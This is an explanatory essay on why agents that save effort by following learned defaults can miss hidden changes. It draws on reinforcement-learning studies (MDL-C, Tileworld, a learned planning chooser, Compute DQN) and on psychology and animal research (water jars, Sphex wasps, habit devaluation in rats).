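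An agent that forms habits in this way doesn't necessarily save computation. Both networks run at every step, even when they agree, although agreement shortens the response in the Stroop simulation. Moskovitz and colleagues regard the limit on complexity as an aid to learning and do not assume a fixed limit on the agent's resources. A penalty meant to help the agent generalise can therefore make a habit outlast its usefulness, so the simulations are stronger evidence that agents stick to routines than that they do so to save computation.

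The balance depends on how strongly training penalises complexity. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, varied the strength of this penalty. When the penalty was strong, the default became almost uniform and the control policy had to override it constantly. When it was weak, the default nearly always picked the right action, but only by becoming very complex. The total description was shortest at an intermediate penalty, where the default handled the most frequent behaviour and left the exceptions to the control policy.

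### Why a simple default can help on new tasks

An agent that has met only a few tasks can't easily separate what they have in common from what is specific to each. A complex default can encode both, while a simple one can encode only what helps across most of them. Moskovitz and colleagues tested whether a simple default gives an agent a head start on new tasks, using a grid of four connected rooms. For the first 20,000 episodes, the goal appeared only in two of the rooms. For the next 20,000, it appeared only in the other two, and the agent had 25 steps to reach it instead of 100.

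The default learned to ignore the goal and to rely on the agent's position and last move, which usually meant heading for the nearest door. This was still useful when the goals moved to the other rooms. The agent learned to reach them faster than an agent whose default had no complexity penalty and had overfitted to the old goals. A third agent, whose designers had hidden the goal from its default by hand, also adapted quickly. The advantage evidently came from ignoring the goal, and MDL-C produced a default that did so without a designer having to hide the goal.

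In another test there were two possible goals, and a cue marked the one with the reward. After 8,000 episodes, the cue began to mark the goal without the reward. This is a novelty in the narrow sense, because it breaks the assumption behind following the cue. MDL-C's default had learned to ignore the cue, so it was not made wrong by the change, and the agent coped better than one with an unrestricted default. A default that uses fewer features of a situation depends on fewer assumptions that a change could break. But the agents in both tests adapted over thousands of further episodes, so the results don't show how well such an agent would do the first time it met a change such as a locked gate.

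A default without the complexity penalty can prevent learning. In a simulation of a pole on a cart, an agent with this kind of default had to swing a hanging pole upright and was rewarded only for success. It did very well if its previous task had been an easier version of the swing-up, but it never learned to swing the pole up if its previous task had been to balance a pole that was already upright. MDL-C agents improved on the swing-up task as they gained experience of the other tasks.

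Moskovitz and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the learned default falls short of the best default in hindsight. The average shortfall after K tasks is at most proportional to 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of tasks halves the bound. A better default lets the control policy learn each new task faster. The proof assumes that every task comes independently from the same distribution. Heading for the nearest door is a good default while the doors stay open, but if someone locked them, the agent would be penalized for departing from that default while it learned another way through.

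## Why an agent that saves effort can miss a change

An agent that thinks only when it seems worthwhile has to judge this before it knows what the thinking would reveal. The argument that saving effort makes agents fragile starts from that difficulty. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Thinking is costly.
2. The agent thinks only when it expects the benefit to exceed the cost.
3. It bases that expectation on past experience and on signals that are cheap to read, such as how familiar a scene looks.
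4. Some changes leave those signals as they were.
5. Therefore the agent follows its default in some of the cases where the default is worst.

Suppose workers dig a trench across the delivery robot's garden route and put the paving back before filling the trench. The path looks unchanged to the robot's camera. The robot could read the maintenance office's online list of works before it sets out, but on every previous morning the list contained nothing that affected the route. So the robot skips the list, drives onto the paving and falls into the trench.

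The premises don't quite establish the conclusion. They imply that the agent will keep its default after some changes, but those changes might all be harmless. We also have to assume that some harmful changes don't affect the signals the agent can check with little effort. This seems safe to assume, since a deeper trench under the paving is more dangerous but no easier to see.

Saving effort causes an agent to miss a change only if more effort would have revealed it. In this example, the robot would have learned about the trench if it had read the list.

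### When a check is worth making

Reading the list is a check, a small piece of deliberation that looks for a change before the agent acts on its default. It is worth making when

chance of a change × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose dangerous works appear on the route on 1 morning in 1,000, the list mentions 80% of them, and the robot loses 500 units if it falls and 0.5 if it reads the list. The expected benefit of reading the list is 0.001 × 0.8 × 500 = 0.4, so the robot does better on average if it skips it. If dangerous works appear on 1 morning in 100, the benefit is 4, eight times the loss from reading. The break-even point is 1 morning in 800.

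The robot therefore needs a good estimate of a small probability, and past mornings provide only weak evidence. If the chance of a change were 0.001 each morning, about 5% of robots would still get through 3,000 mornings without meeting one. So after 3,000 uneventful mornings, or more than eight years of daily deliveries, the robot can be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 0.001. That is low enough to justify skipping the list if the loss is 500. But if a fall might also injure someone, and the loss is 5,000, the break-even chance drops to 1 in 8,000. The robot would then need about 24,000 uneventful mornings, or 66 years, before it could skip the list with the same confidence.

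An agent that uses a single best estimate will stop checking much sooner. One common rule, due to Laplace, puts the chance of a change at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* uneventful cases. With a loss of 500, a robot that followed this rule would stop reading the list after about 800 mornings, and would then find out about a trench only when it fell in.

These calculations also assume that the chance of a change stays the same. If the university starts laying heating pipes across the campus, the chance may suddenly rise to 1 in 100. The 3,000 mornings without a change before the project are then very weak evidence about what will happen the next morning.

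Some changes do a little damage every day until someone notices. Suppose that, again with a chance of 0.001 each morning, the path becomes rough enough to damage parcels. Each delivery then loses 10 units, and the robot can discover this only through a check that always works but uses 0.5 units. A robot that counts only the benefit to the next delivery, like the myopic agents described earlier, waits about 50 mornings between checks. If it checked every 10 mornings instead, it would lose an average of about 0.1 units per morning to checks and undiscovered damage, compared with about 0.26.

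### Objections to the argument

Computing keeps getting cheaper, and a lower cost of thinking makes agents safer because it justifies checking for less likely changes. But even a very small cost leaves a break-even point below which checking isn't worthwhile. If reading the list cost 0.3 instead of 0.5, the robot should read it even when dangerous works appear on only 1 morning in 1,000. At a cost of 0.01, it should still skip the list if the chance of a change is below 1 in 40,000. Some costs, such as a supervisor's attention, also depend little on the price of computing.

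A designer can also require a check regardless of its expected benefit. Pilots go through a checklist before take-off even when they expect to find nothing wrong, and the robot could have a similar rule. This defeats the second premise for every change the designer has thought of. But the check becomes part of the default and depends on its own assumptions. If the maintenance office moves its list to a new web page and leaves the old one up, the robot will read an out-of-date list every morning.

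Agents can use better signals than simple familiarity. For example, a designer can train several networks separately and have the agent stop to think when their predictions differ. This works well if the change affects the networks' input. But networks all trained on pictures of solid paving will probably all predict that the paving over the trench is safe, while their predictions might differ for a harmless chalk drawing.

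Many hidden changes become apparent once the agent acts. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) proposes that an agent should compare its observations with its expectations, look for the cause of any mismatch and repair the part of its knowledge that is wrong. For instance, an underwater vehicle that keeps veering to the right might consider a cross current or a misaligned propeller. This works well when losses build up slowly, because the vehicle has time to correct its course, but it comes too late for a robot that discovers a trench only by falling into it.

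Finally, the default may still be the best action. Boult and colleagues measure this with regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action in the same situation. If the road is flooded on the morning the gardeners narrow the garden path, the garden may still be the better route. The robot's regret is then zero, and it loses nothing by missing both changes. A count of the changes an agent misses can therefore greatly exaggerate the harm. The argument still holds because it concerns only some cases, but it doesn't establish how common those cases are.

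### Visible and hidden changes

Most of these objections apply better to changes that look unfamiliar than to changes that leave the scene looking familiar. A robot that has learned to be wary of strange scenes will probably stop when it sees a digger parked on the path, but the paving over the trench gives it no obvious reason to think.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, provide terms for this difference. A world novelty is a state of the world that differs by more than a set threshold from every state the agent has been in. An observation novelty differs in the same way in what reaches the agent through its sensors. An agent novelty is an input that the agent itself can't match to anything it knows, or that it flags as new. The framework names several combinations, which can overlap:

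| Type | Definition | Example on the robot's route |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | The world and the observation are new, and the agent flags them | A digger blocks the path and the robot stops |
| Imperceptible | The world is new but the observation is not | Paving covers the trench |
| Ignored | The world or the observation is new, but the agent does not flag it | Warning signs stand by the path and the robot drives on |
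| Faux | The world is not new, but the observation is, or the agent flags it | A smear on the camera makes the path look strange |
| Managed | The world is new, but this causes little or no regret | The path has new paving that is just as sound |

Whether an agent can perceive a change depends on where it has looked. The robot gets no new observation from the trench while it relies on its camera, but it gets one as soon as it reads the list. The argument about saving effort applies mainly to changes like this, which a glance misses but a check that takes more effort would reveal.

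The agent that balances a pole on a cart can't detect every change from a single reading. Each reading gives it four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. None of them records a sideways force, so a reading can be identical with or without the force. The force shows up only in the next reading, which differs from the one the agent's simulation predicted.

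Boult and colleagues found that these prediction errors grew with the sideways force. The errors also grew when the researchers changed the strength of the agent's own push, although reasonable changes didn't make the agent worse at balancing the pole. An agent that stopped to think whenever its predictions failed would therefore discover the harmful force, but would also waste time on a change it could have ignored.

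Langley classifies changes by the part of the environment they affect. A change may alter space and the conditions in it, such as ocean currents; the kinds of object present; the processes at work, such as how fast a vehicle turns; or the constraints, such as natural laws and the rules of a race. In Langley's example, a robot that collects objects may be unaffected by a change in the landscape's colour, but a change in the objects' density may affect how it handles them.

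Langley also proposes testing the hypothesis that agents will recover more easily from new kinds of object than from changes in how things interact. That seems plausible, partly because an agent can often see a new object before it acts, but may have to act to discover that an interaction has changed.

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) instead defines novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of any agent's experience. By that definition, the trench is novel even for a robot that always takes the road. The definition is convenient for generating test environments, but it doesn't show which agents' defaults have become dangerous.

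### Luchins's water jars

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people kept using a familiar method on problems that looked like earlier ones, and so missed a better or correct method. He called this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set or attitude.

Each problem gives the capacities of three jars and asks for a certain amount of water. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, one can measure 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. In the usual procedure, described by Shulman (1951) in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, participants first solved six problems that required this long method, then two that also had a shorter solution. In an example from Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target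 is 20. The long method gives 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 also works.

The practised long method fails on the ninth problem, which asks for 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3. It gives 42, while the correct solution is to subtract 3 from 28. This is a hidden change in the sense used above, because the problem looks like the others and only working through the numbers shows that the method no longer fits. The last two problems again allow both methods.

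In one group of first-year college students, 77% of the solutions to the first two test problems used the long method. Shulman objected that this might be efficient. Someone who has practised the long method can apply it in a few seconds, and would probably need more time to find the short one. The objection doesn't apply to the ninth problem, where the long method gives the wrong answer.

*Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) varied the amount of practice among 81 students. Without practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first two test problems. After ten practice problems, nobody did. It took more practice to lower the success rate on the problem that the long method cannot solve. Without practice, 95% solved it, and everyone did after five or ten practice problems, but the rate fell to 75% after twenty and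 43% after forty. Luchins had reported that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. The groups averaged fewer than 14 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall decline was large.

This decline could mean that people took a longer run of successes as evidence that checking was unnecessary, but repetition could also have strengthened a habit without their weighing any evidence. Experiments that vary the time available for thinking are more informative. Shulman describes one by Rokeach, who made people wait for different lengths of time between seeing a problem and writing the answer. Those with the least time to reflect stuck to the old method most.

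Luchins also gave schoolchildren the problems as a speed test that would affect their grades, while experimenters commented on how slow they were. Under this pressure, 97% failed the problem that required the short method, compared with 58% without it. Some of the children cried, so distress may explain much of the difference. Rokeach's result is better evidence that people rely more on a default when they have less time to think.

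Other results suggest that scarce time is only part of the explanation. According to *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, people who think aloud during the jar task do search for another solution, but they keep starting with the wrong jar. Eye-tracking suggests that those who never find the short method keep focusing on the jars used in the old one. The familiar method influences where they direct their effort. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this. Most of the chess players Bilalic and McLeod (2014) describe missed a checkmate in three moves when a more familiar one in five was available.

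Shulman also found that rats would stick to a route that required more work. Ten rats first learned a short path to food. He then used a harness to make each of them take a long zigzag path about fifty times. After he removed the harness, they often kept taking the long path.

### The Sphex wasp

An even better-known story about rigid behaviour involves a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in alone for what looks like an inspection, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version, she does this forty times and never pulls the cricket straight in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter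 coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879. Fabre repeated it forty times with one wasp, and the others he tested in that colony were just as persistent. But in a second colony, the first wasp he tested seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbours eventually learned to do the same. At a third site, the wasp he tested never did so. Fabre concluded that most wasps were persistent.

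The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham then tested a wasp of another species on several days. Each time, she stopped making the extra inspections after seven at most. H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells reported both this result and the forty repetitions in a 1931 book. The engineer Dean Wooldridge listed that book among his references, but his 1963 account, which Dennett and Hofstadter quoted, included only the forty repetitions.

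In a more systematic test published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps went back into the burrow every time, ten broke out of the routine and pulled the prey in, and five gave up looking for it. The other four didn't finish for other reasons. So wasps do repeat the routine, but many can break out of it.

Going back into the burrow may also be useful to the wasp. Keijzer reports that some wasps go inside to turn round, and that parasites might give them a reason to inspect the burrow again. Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that can get stuck. A short trip into the burrow may be worth the effort to avoid such problems, especially if few wasps meet an experimenter who keeps moving the cricket.

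The story of the persistent wasp is weak evidence that saving effort makes agents rigid, because she keeps repeating the same check instead of skipping it to save effort. A robot might do the same if its designer had required a check before every delivery.

### Knowing what to ignore

Dennett used the wasp story again in "Cognitive Wheels", a 1984 paper on the frame problem. The name comes from work in logic by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who discussed in 1969 how to describe an action's effects without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers also use it for the broader problem of how an agent can know, with little effort, what it may ignore.

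Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The robot knows this but hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb too, and it is blown up. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes while this robot is still deducing them, just after it has established that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot is designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, but the bomb explodes while it is still identifying thousands of them to ignore.

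This problem affects the calculation of whether a check is worthwhile, because the calculation starts with a particular change that someone has already thought of. Suppose the delivery robot's route depends on 1,000 separate assumptions, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of failing on a given morning. Together they give roughly the same 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster as before. Each check uses 0.5 units, so checking them all would use 500 units every morning, as much as the robot would lose in the fall, for an expected benefit of about 0.4. The robot could check only the assumptions that matter today, but it would first have to work out which those are.

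A general warning signal such as prediction error can respond to many kinds of change without a list of them. However, it can raise false alarms, and the robot must act before the signal can detect anything. A designer can instead decide in advance which features the robot should attend to. Boult and colleagues advise caution about this, because a new state of the world may affect a task in unpredictable ways. For example, the robot might safely ignore the colour of the paving for years, until the maintenance office starts marking unsafe slabs with yellow paint.

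## Reflex, habit and planning in worlds that change

A plan gives an agent a reason to ignore some options. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting this afternoon can stop considering other ways to spend it, turn down invitations that clash, and just work out how to get there. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) based a design for artificial agents on this observation in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. Because the world may change while an agent is thinking, they proposed that it should commit to its plans and let them limit what it thinks about next.

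An agent forms such a plan by deliberating. Once the agent adopts it, the plan becomes a default, because the agent follows it if it thinks no further.

### When to reopen a plan

In this design, a filter compares each new option with the agent's existing plans. It passes compatible options on to deliberation and drops incompatible ones, unless they meet a condition that the designer has marked as important enough to reopen the plan. To be worth using, the filter has to need much less computation than deliberation does, so it may have to be crude. For example, it might reject anything that overlaps in time with what the agent already intends to do.

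Plans should also leave details open. Someone who plans to buy a book can decide later which route to take to the shop and how to pay. An agent can't foresee much about the distant future, so settling details early is often wasted work.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie brings a new picture tube to fix a faulty display, but finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down. Reconsidering the plan is worthwhile here, because turning a knob is far cheaper than replacing a tube. In another version, the old tube can be repaired. Rosie compares repair with replacement at length and chooses repair, which is slightly better, but the comparison takes more time than the improvement is worth. In a third, Rosie fits the tube it brought without considering a slightly better spare in the room, which is a mistake only if comparing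 the two would have been quick.

They call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan in such a case, and bold when it carries on. No design can make the right choice every time. An agent would have to know the result of deliberating in advance to deliberate only when it would lead to a worthwhile change, and then it might as well switch without deliberating.

They suggest that an agent could raise its own threshold after too much fruitless deliberation and lower it after too many missed opportunities. The first adjustment is easier because an agent knows when it has deliberated and kept its plan. If it never looked at the spare tube, it will seldom find out that the spare was better.

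### Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated world for comparing such strategies. An agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and scores points by filling holes with tiles. Objects appear and disappear at rates the researcher sets, so a hole may vanish while the agent is on its way there or still deciding where to go.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation to compare bold agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed quickly. When planning was slower, bold agents did better relative to cautious ones.

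The time an agent takes to plan matters because the world can change while it plans. Suppose a hole is 20 moves away and has a 1% chance of vanishing in each unit of time. An agent that walks straight there takes 20 units, and the hole is still open about 82% of the time. If the agent stops for 4 units to replan before every move, the trip takes 100 units, and the hole is still open only about 37% of the time. If replanning took no time, the agent could do it before every move without delay, and could turn to another hole as soon as this one vanished.

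In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and scored more when a tile's shape matched the hole. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, running each combination 51 times. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates.

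Commitment helped most when the world changed at an intermediate rate. In a slow world, an agent usually has time to think about everything, so thinking less helps little. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options to consider and less time to consider them, so commitment helps more. At still higher rates, the agent fails at most of its tasks, so each opportunity it misses by sticking to its plan matters more. In the fastest world, both agents scored very poorly.

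Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack therefore found no rate of change at which constant reconsideration worked best. Pollack's richer world may explain the difference, since it gave the agent more to think about each time it stopped to reconsider. In either case, the best level of commitment depends on the world and on how fast the agent thinks.

A vanished hole breaks the agent's current plan, but it isn't a new situation if the designer allowed for vanishing holes when choosing the agent's level of commitment. The agent would face a new situation if the world suddenly began to change much faster. An agent tuned to a slow world would then keep walking towards holes that no longer exist, and it would need some way to notice that its level of commitment was out of date.

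### How psychologists test for habits

The Tileworld researchers set their agents' commitment by hand. In animals, commitment can grow with practice, and psychologists have a standard way to measure this.

Drummond and Niv (2020) explain the test through two rival theories of learning. According to Edward Tolman, a rat that learns to press a lever for food learns which outcome the action brings, so it should press less if it stops wanting the food or if pressing stops producing it. According to Edward Thorndike, the reward only strengthens the link between a situation and a response. The rat should then keep pressing at first in either case, because what it has learned doesn't include the food.

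Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe a typical experiment. Researchers train hungry rats to press a lever and then enter a food tray to collect a pellet. They then make the pellets worthless, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the food with illness. When they give the rats the lever again, they deliver no food. If pellets arrived during this test, the rats could learn from them that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and a drop in pressing wouldn't show whether the rats had used what they already knew.

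Rats moderately trained to press a lever for food press much less once the food is no longer valuable to them, but extensively trained rats press about as much as before. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual.

Extensive training doesn't always produce a habit. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to each food's value however long they train. Entering the food tray, the last step before the reward, also seems to remain sensitive to the food's value, though the evidence is weaker.

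Brain damage can disrupt either habitual or goal-directed behaviour and leave the other intact. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remain goal-directed even after extensive training. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes rats behave habitually after only moderate training. This suggests that the brain has two systems, either of which can take over from the other.

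In the devaluation test, the rats keep pressing even though they have eaten the food since it lost its value, so they have had the chance to learn about the change. In the wasp experiments and the water-jar problems, it is hard to rule out that the subjects lacked that chance. But the devaluation test doesn't show that the rats press to save effort. Several models based on different explanations reproduce the same behaviour.

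### Choosing the more certain system

In the model of Daw and colleagues, the habit system stores a number for each action in each situation, which estimates the reward that will eventually follow. The planning system instead learns what each action leads to, and calculates an action's value by following its possible consequences step by step. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and the food becomes worthless, the planning system uses the food's new value when it calculates the value of pressing the lever. The habit system's estimate stays high until the rat presses the lever again and experiences the result.

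Both systems also estimate their own uncertainty, and for each action the model uses the value estimate from the more certain system. Early in training, the planning system is more certain because it makes better use of limited experience. One new fact about the food immediately affects the value of every action that leads to it, whereas the habit system has to pass the same information back through its stored numbers one step at a time.

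Both systems become more certain with training, but the researchers assume that each step of a search adds some error, because a real planner can't follow every path. Looking up a stored number, as the habit system does, adds almost none. After enough practice, the habit system becomes more certain than the planning system for the lever, which is two steps from the food, but not for the food tray, which is one step away. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, and the planning system remains more certain. The simulations match the main findings in rats.

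This model doesn't include a penalty for time or effort. The simulated rat follows its habit because it expects the habit to be more accurate. Limited computing power matters only because it causes errors in the search. So the model is evidence that an agent could form rigid habits even if it had no reason to hurry.

The model also shows how an agent can be certain and wrong. The habit system's certainty comes from the training trials, when pressing the lever led to food the rat wanted. Making the food worthless changes neither the stored number nor the system's certainty about it.

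### Weighing information against delay

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, do include the cost of time. Their habit system stores a range of possible values for each action, with a probability for each value. The agent uses these to calculate how much it would gain on average from knowing an action's true value. It deliberates about action *a* only when

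VPI(*a*) > R̄ · τ

Here VPI(*a*) is the value of perfect information about the action, R̄ is the average reward the agent has recently earned per unit of time, and τ is the time deliberation takes. The right-hand side is the reward the agent could have earned by acting instead of thinking.

In the earlier example, the default is worth 10 and the alternative is equally likely to be worth 16 or 0, so knowing the alternative's true value is worth 3 on average. Suppose deliberation takes two seconds. An agent that has been earning 1 unit per second gives up 2 units by deliberating, so it should think. If it has been earning 2 units per second, it gives up 4, so it should act at once. An agent that has been doing well therefore thinks less. Because R̄ is an average of past rewards, the agent can keep thinking less for a while after a change has made those rewards unavailable.

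Training narrows the habit system's range of possible values for each action. More information is then unlikely to change the choice, so the agent stops deliberating. When two actions are about equally good, their ranges still overlap after long training, and deliberation remains worthwhile. This explains why rats with two options stay goal-directed. The model also fits the finding that rats learning a maze pause at a junction and look back and forth between the paths, but do this much less after extensive training.

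Keramati and colleagues assume that deliberation gives the exact value of an action, and they acknowledge that the agent may choose poorly between habit and planning when this assumption is false. They also point out that if someone tells a person about a change, the person's planning system can use the news at once, but the stored habit values and the estimated benefit of deliberating stay the same. An agent that chooses this way may have the information it needs and still not use it. This is a precise version of the argument that saving effort makes agents fragile, since the signal that should trigger deliberation comes from experience before the change.

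Later models distinguish less sharply between habit and planning. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) criticises the assumption that a planner always searches to unlimited depth. In its model, the agent searches fewer steps ahead as its stored values improve, so it shifts gradually from planning to habit. In a simulation from *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times* (2024), the goal moves after 100 trials, which makes the agent's learned default misleading. The agent then takes longer to respond, and its responses stay closer to the old default when it has less time.

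Both arbitration models reproduce the effect of extensive training, so that effect can't show whether rats form habits to be accurate or to save time. A better test would vary the average reward without changing the accuracy of either system. The formula of Keramati and colleagues predicts that a higher average reward should make behaviour more habitual. The model of Daw and colleagues has no term for the average reward, so it doesn't predict this.

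### An agent that learns when to plan

The researchers set the rules in these models, but Labiosa and Hanna let an artificial agent learn its own. At each decision, a trained controller, called the chooser, either has the reactive policy choose one step or has the planner work out a short, medium or long sequence of steps, which the agent then carries out in full.

They tested the agent in five environments. In Box Push, the agent has to push three boxes onto targets in a small grid, and a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck permanently. DoorKey is the task with the key and the locked door. In Fetch, a robot arm reaches for a target past obstacles. Maze is a grid of walls, and Navigation requires smooth movement around obstacles. Each environment had 20 layouts, and the reactive policy trained on half of them.

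The chooser's inputs are the distance to the goal, its own previous choice and a score for how uncertain the reactive policy is, along with the same information from the previous three decisions. They don't include the layout. If they did, the chooser could make errors in unfamiliar layouts, just as the reactive policy does.

The uncertainty score comes from the four neural networks that make up the reactive policy. In Fetch and Navigation, it measures how much their proposed movements differ. In the other environments, each network assigns a probability to every possible move. The score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is highest when they are spread evenly.

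Entropy can't distinguish disagreement between networks from indecision. If two networks give nearly all their probability to going left and two give it to going right, the average is 50% each. It is also 50% each if all four rate the two moves equally, in which case planning might gain nothing. Entropy is low when all four give a high probability to the same wrong move.

The returns below are averages over 30 training runs with different random seeds, each tested for 300 episodes. They include the time spent thinking and acting, so a return of −24.3 means the agent used 24.3 units of time.

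| Environment | Learned chooser | Always react | Always plan short | Always plan medium | Always plan long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −306.1 | −44.7 | −59.8 |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −126.7 | −27.2 | −32.0 |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −51.0 | −70.7 | −30.0 |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −89.6 | −37.8 | −24.5 |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | −45.4 | −46.9 |

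The chooser beat every fixed strategy in all five environments. In Fetch it took less than half as long as the best fixed strategy, but in Navigation it saved only about 4%. In Box Push and Maze, always making short plans was much worse than always reacting, even though the planner had a correct model of the world. Box Push requires long sequences of moves, and a short search doesn't go far enough ahead to find them.

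Labiosa and Hanna then removed one part of the chooser's information at a time. The average return over the five environments fell from −24.1 to −36.8 without the uncertainty score, and to −43.5 without the history of earlier decisions. Most of this loss came from Box Push, where the return fell to −73.9 without the score and −110.7 without the history. In the other four environments, the average fell from about −24 to −28 without the score, and to −27 without the history. The agent can't undo a mistake in Box Push, so knowing when to distrust the default apparently matters most in environments like that.

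The history probably helps because it shows whether the agent is making progress. In Navigation, the reactive policy sometimes got stuck against objects, and the chooser seemed to detect this and switch to planning. The delivery robot could use the same kind of signal if it kept pushing at a locked gate without getting closer to its destination.

### What changes the choice

When planning took more time, the chooser used short, medium and long plans less, all by about the same proportion. It therefore seems to have learned when to plan but not how far ahead.

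The agent also planned less when its movements were unreliable. Adding a small amount of noise to its actions raised the share of reactive choices from about 45% to 70% and cut the share of long plans from about 20% to 5%. An early slip can spoil all the later steps of a long plan. With still more noise, the agent chose short and medium plans slightly more often again.

These agents can't reconsider a plan once they start it, so they are as bold as the boldest agents in Tileworld. An agent that could abandon a plan partway through might have less reason to avoid long plans in a noisy world.

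In a further experiment on Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's moves. As the policy's uncertainty fell, the chooser gradually stopped planning. Labiosa and Hanna describe this as the best strategy once the reactive policy is competent. They didn't test whether the chooser would return to planning if the reactive policy got worse, but suggest this for later work.

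### What was unfamiliar, and to which part of the agent

Because the planner had a correct model, the agent could override a bad default by choosing to plan. But a delivery robot whose map still showed a closed garden gate as open would spend effort deliberating and still choose the same wrong action.

The world also did not change while the agent planned. Time spent planning lowered the agent's return, but no door closed and no obstacle moved. In Tileworld, by contrast, a hole may disappear before the agent finishes its calculation. The results therefore do not reflect one of the main reasons to act quickly.

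Treating the cost of planning as proportional to the number of steps the planner looks ahead is a simplification. Labiosa and Hanna mention that cost could instead be measured by the number of positions examined. That number can grow much faster, which would make long plans less attractive.

Half of the 20 test layouts were new to the reactive policy, but the chooser had probably trained on all of them, since Labiosa and Hanna report no layouts held out from its training. It may have learned that certain starting distances or patterns of progress meant planning would help. In three environments, the chooser did nearly as well without the uncertainty score, and Labiosa and Hanna think it used distance and history instead.

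The experiment shows that an agent can learn when its default is unreliable if it has practised on cases where the default fails. New situations are harder because the agent hasn't practised on them. A test could withhold some layouts from both the reactive policy and the chooser during training, or move a wall after training ended. Reporting the results separately for familiar and unfamiliar layouts would also help, because an average over both could hide failures on the unfamiliar ones.

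### Charging an agent for each decision

An agent can also save computation by looking at the world less often. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in Atari video games in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*. They started with DQN, a standard learning program that chooses an action 12 times a second. Their modified version, Compute DQN, also chose how long to hold each action before deciding again, so it could make between 1.5 and 12 decisions a second.

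Each decision reduced the agent's reward by a fixed penalty. For each game, the researchers set the penalty by dividing the total reward of a fully trained DQN agent by the number of decisions it had made. These penalties would have cancelled out the DQN agent's entire reward, so Compute DQN had a strong incentive to decide less often.

The agent averaged 3.6 decisions a second and did better than DQN on 75% of 46 games. The largest gain was 487%, in Amidar, and the largest loss was 30%, in Demon Attack. The improvement is surprising because the aim was to save computation. Both agents trained for 40 million decisions, so the one that decided less often also saw more of each game. This could explain the improvement, but the games where it saved the most computation were not consistently the ones where it gained the most, and slowing DQN to a similar fixed rate helped little.

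How often the agent made decisions varied within each game. In the table-tennis game Pong, it decided more often just before hitting the ball and less often while the ball was travelling away. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the agent's decision rate fell by half early in training, when it was too unskilled to gain much from deciding, and rose again as it improved. A trained agent also decided more often when the ball sped up or the paddle shrank.

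To isolate the effect of the penalty for each decision, Orenstein and colleagues varied it from a tenth to ten times its usual size in three games. A higher penalty made the agent decide less often in all of them. In Pong, it still played well when it decided very rarely, but in Breakout and Asterix, its score fell when the penalty was high. As in Labiosa and Hanna's experiment, the penalty for computation itself caused the agent to rely more on an action it had already chosen.

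An agent can miss a change this way because, at the slowest setting, it holds an action for 40 frames, or two thirds of a second, and can't respond to anything that happens in between. Compute DQN learned to use slow settings at moments when the game had been safe. It had practised dealing with a faster ball in Breakout during training. The researchers didn't alter the games after training, for example by making the ball speed up at a moment when it had always been slow, so their results don't show how quickly the agent would start looking more often.

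## How language models are made to think more or less

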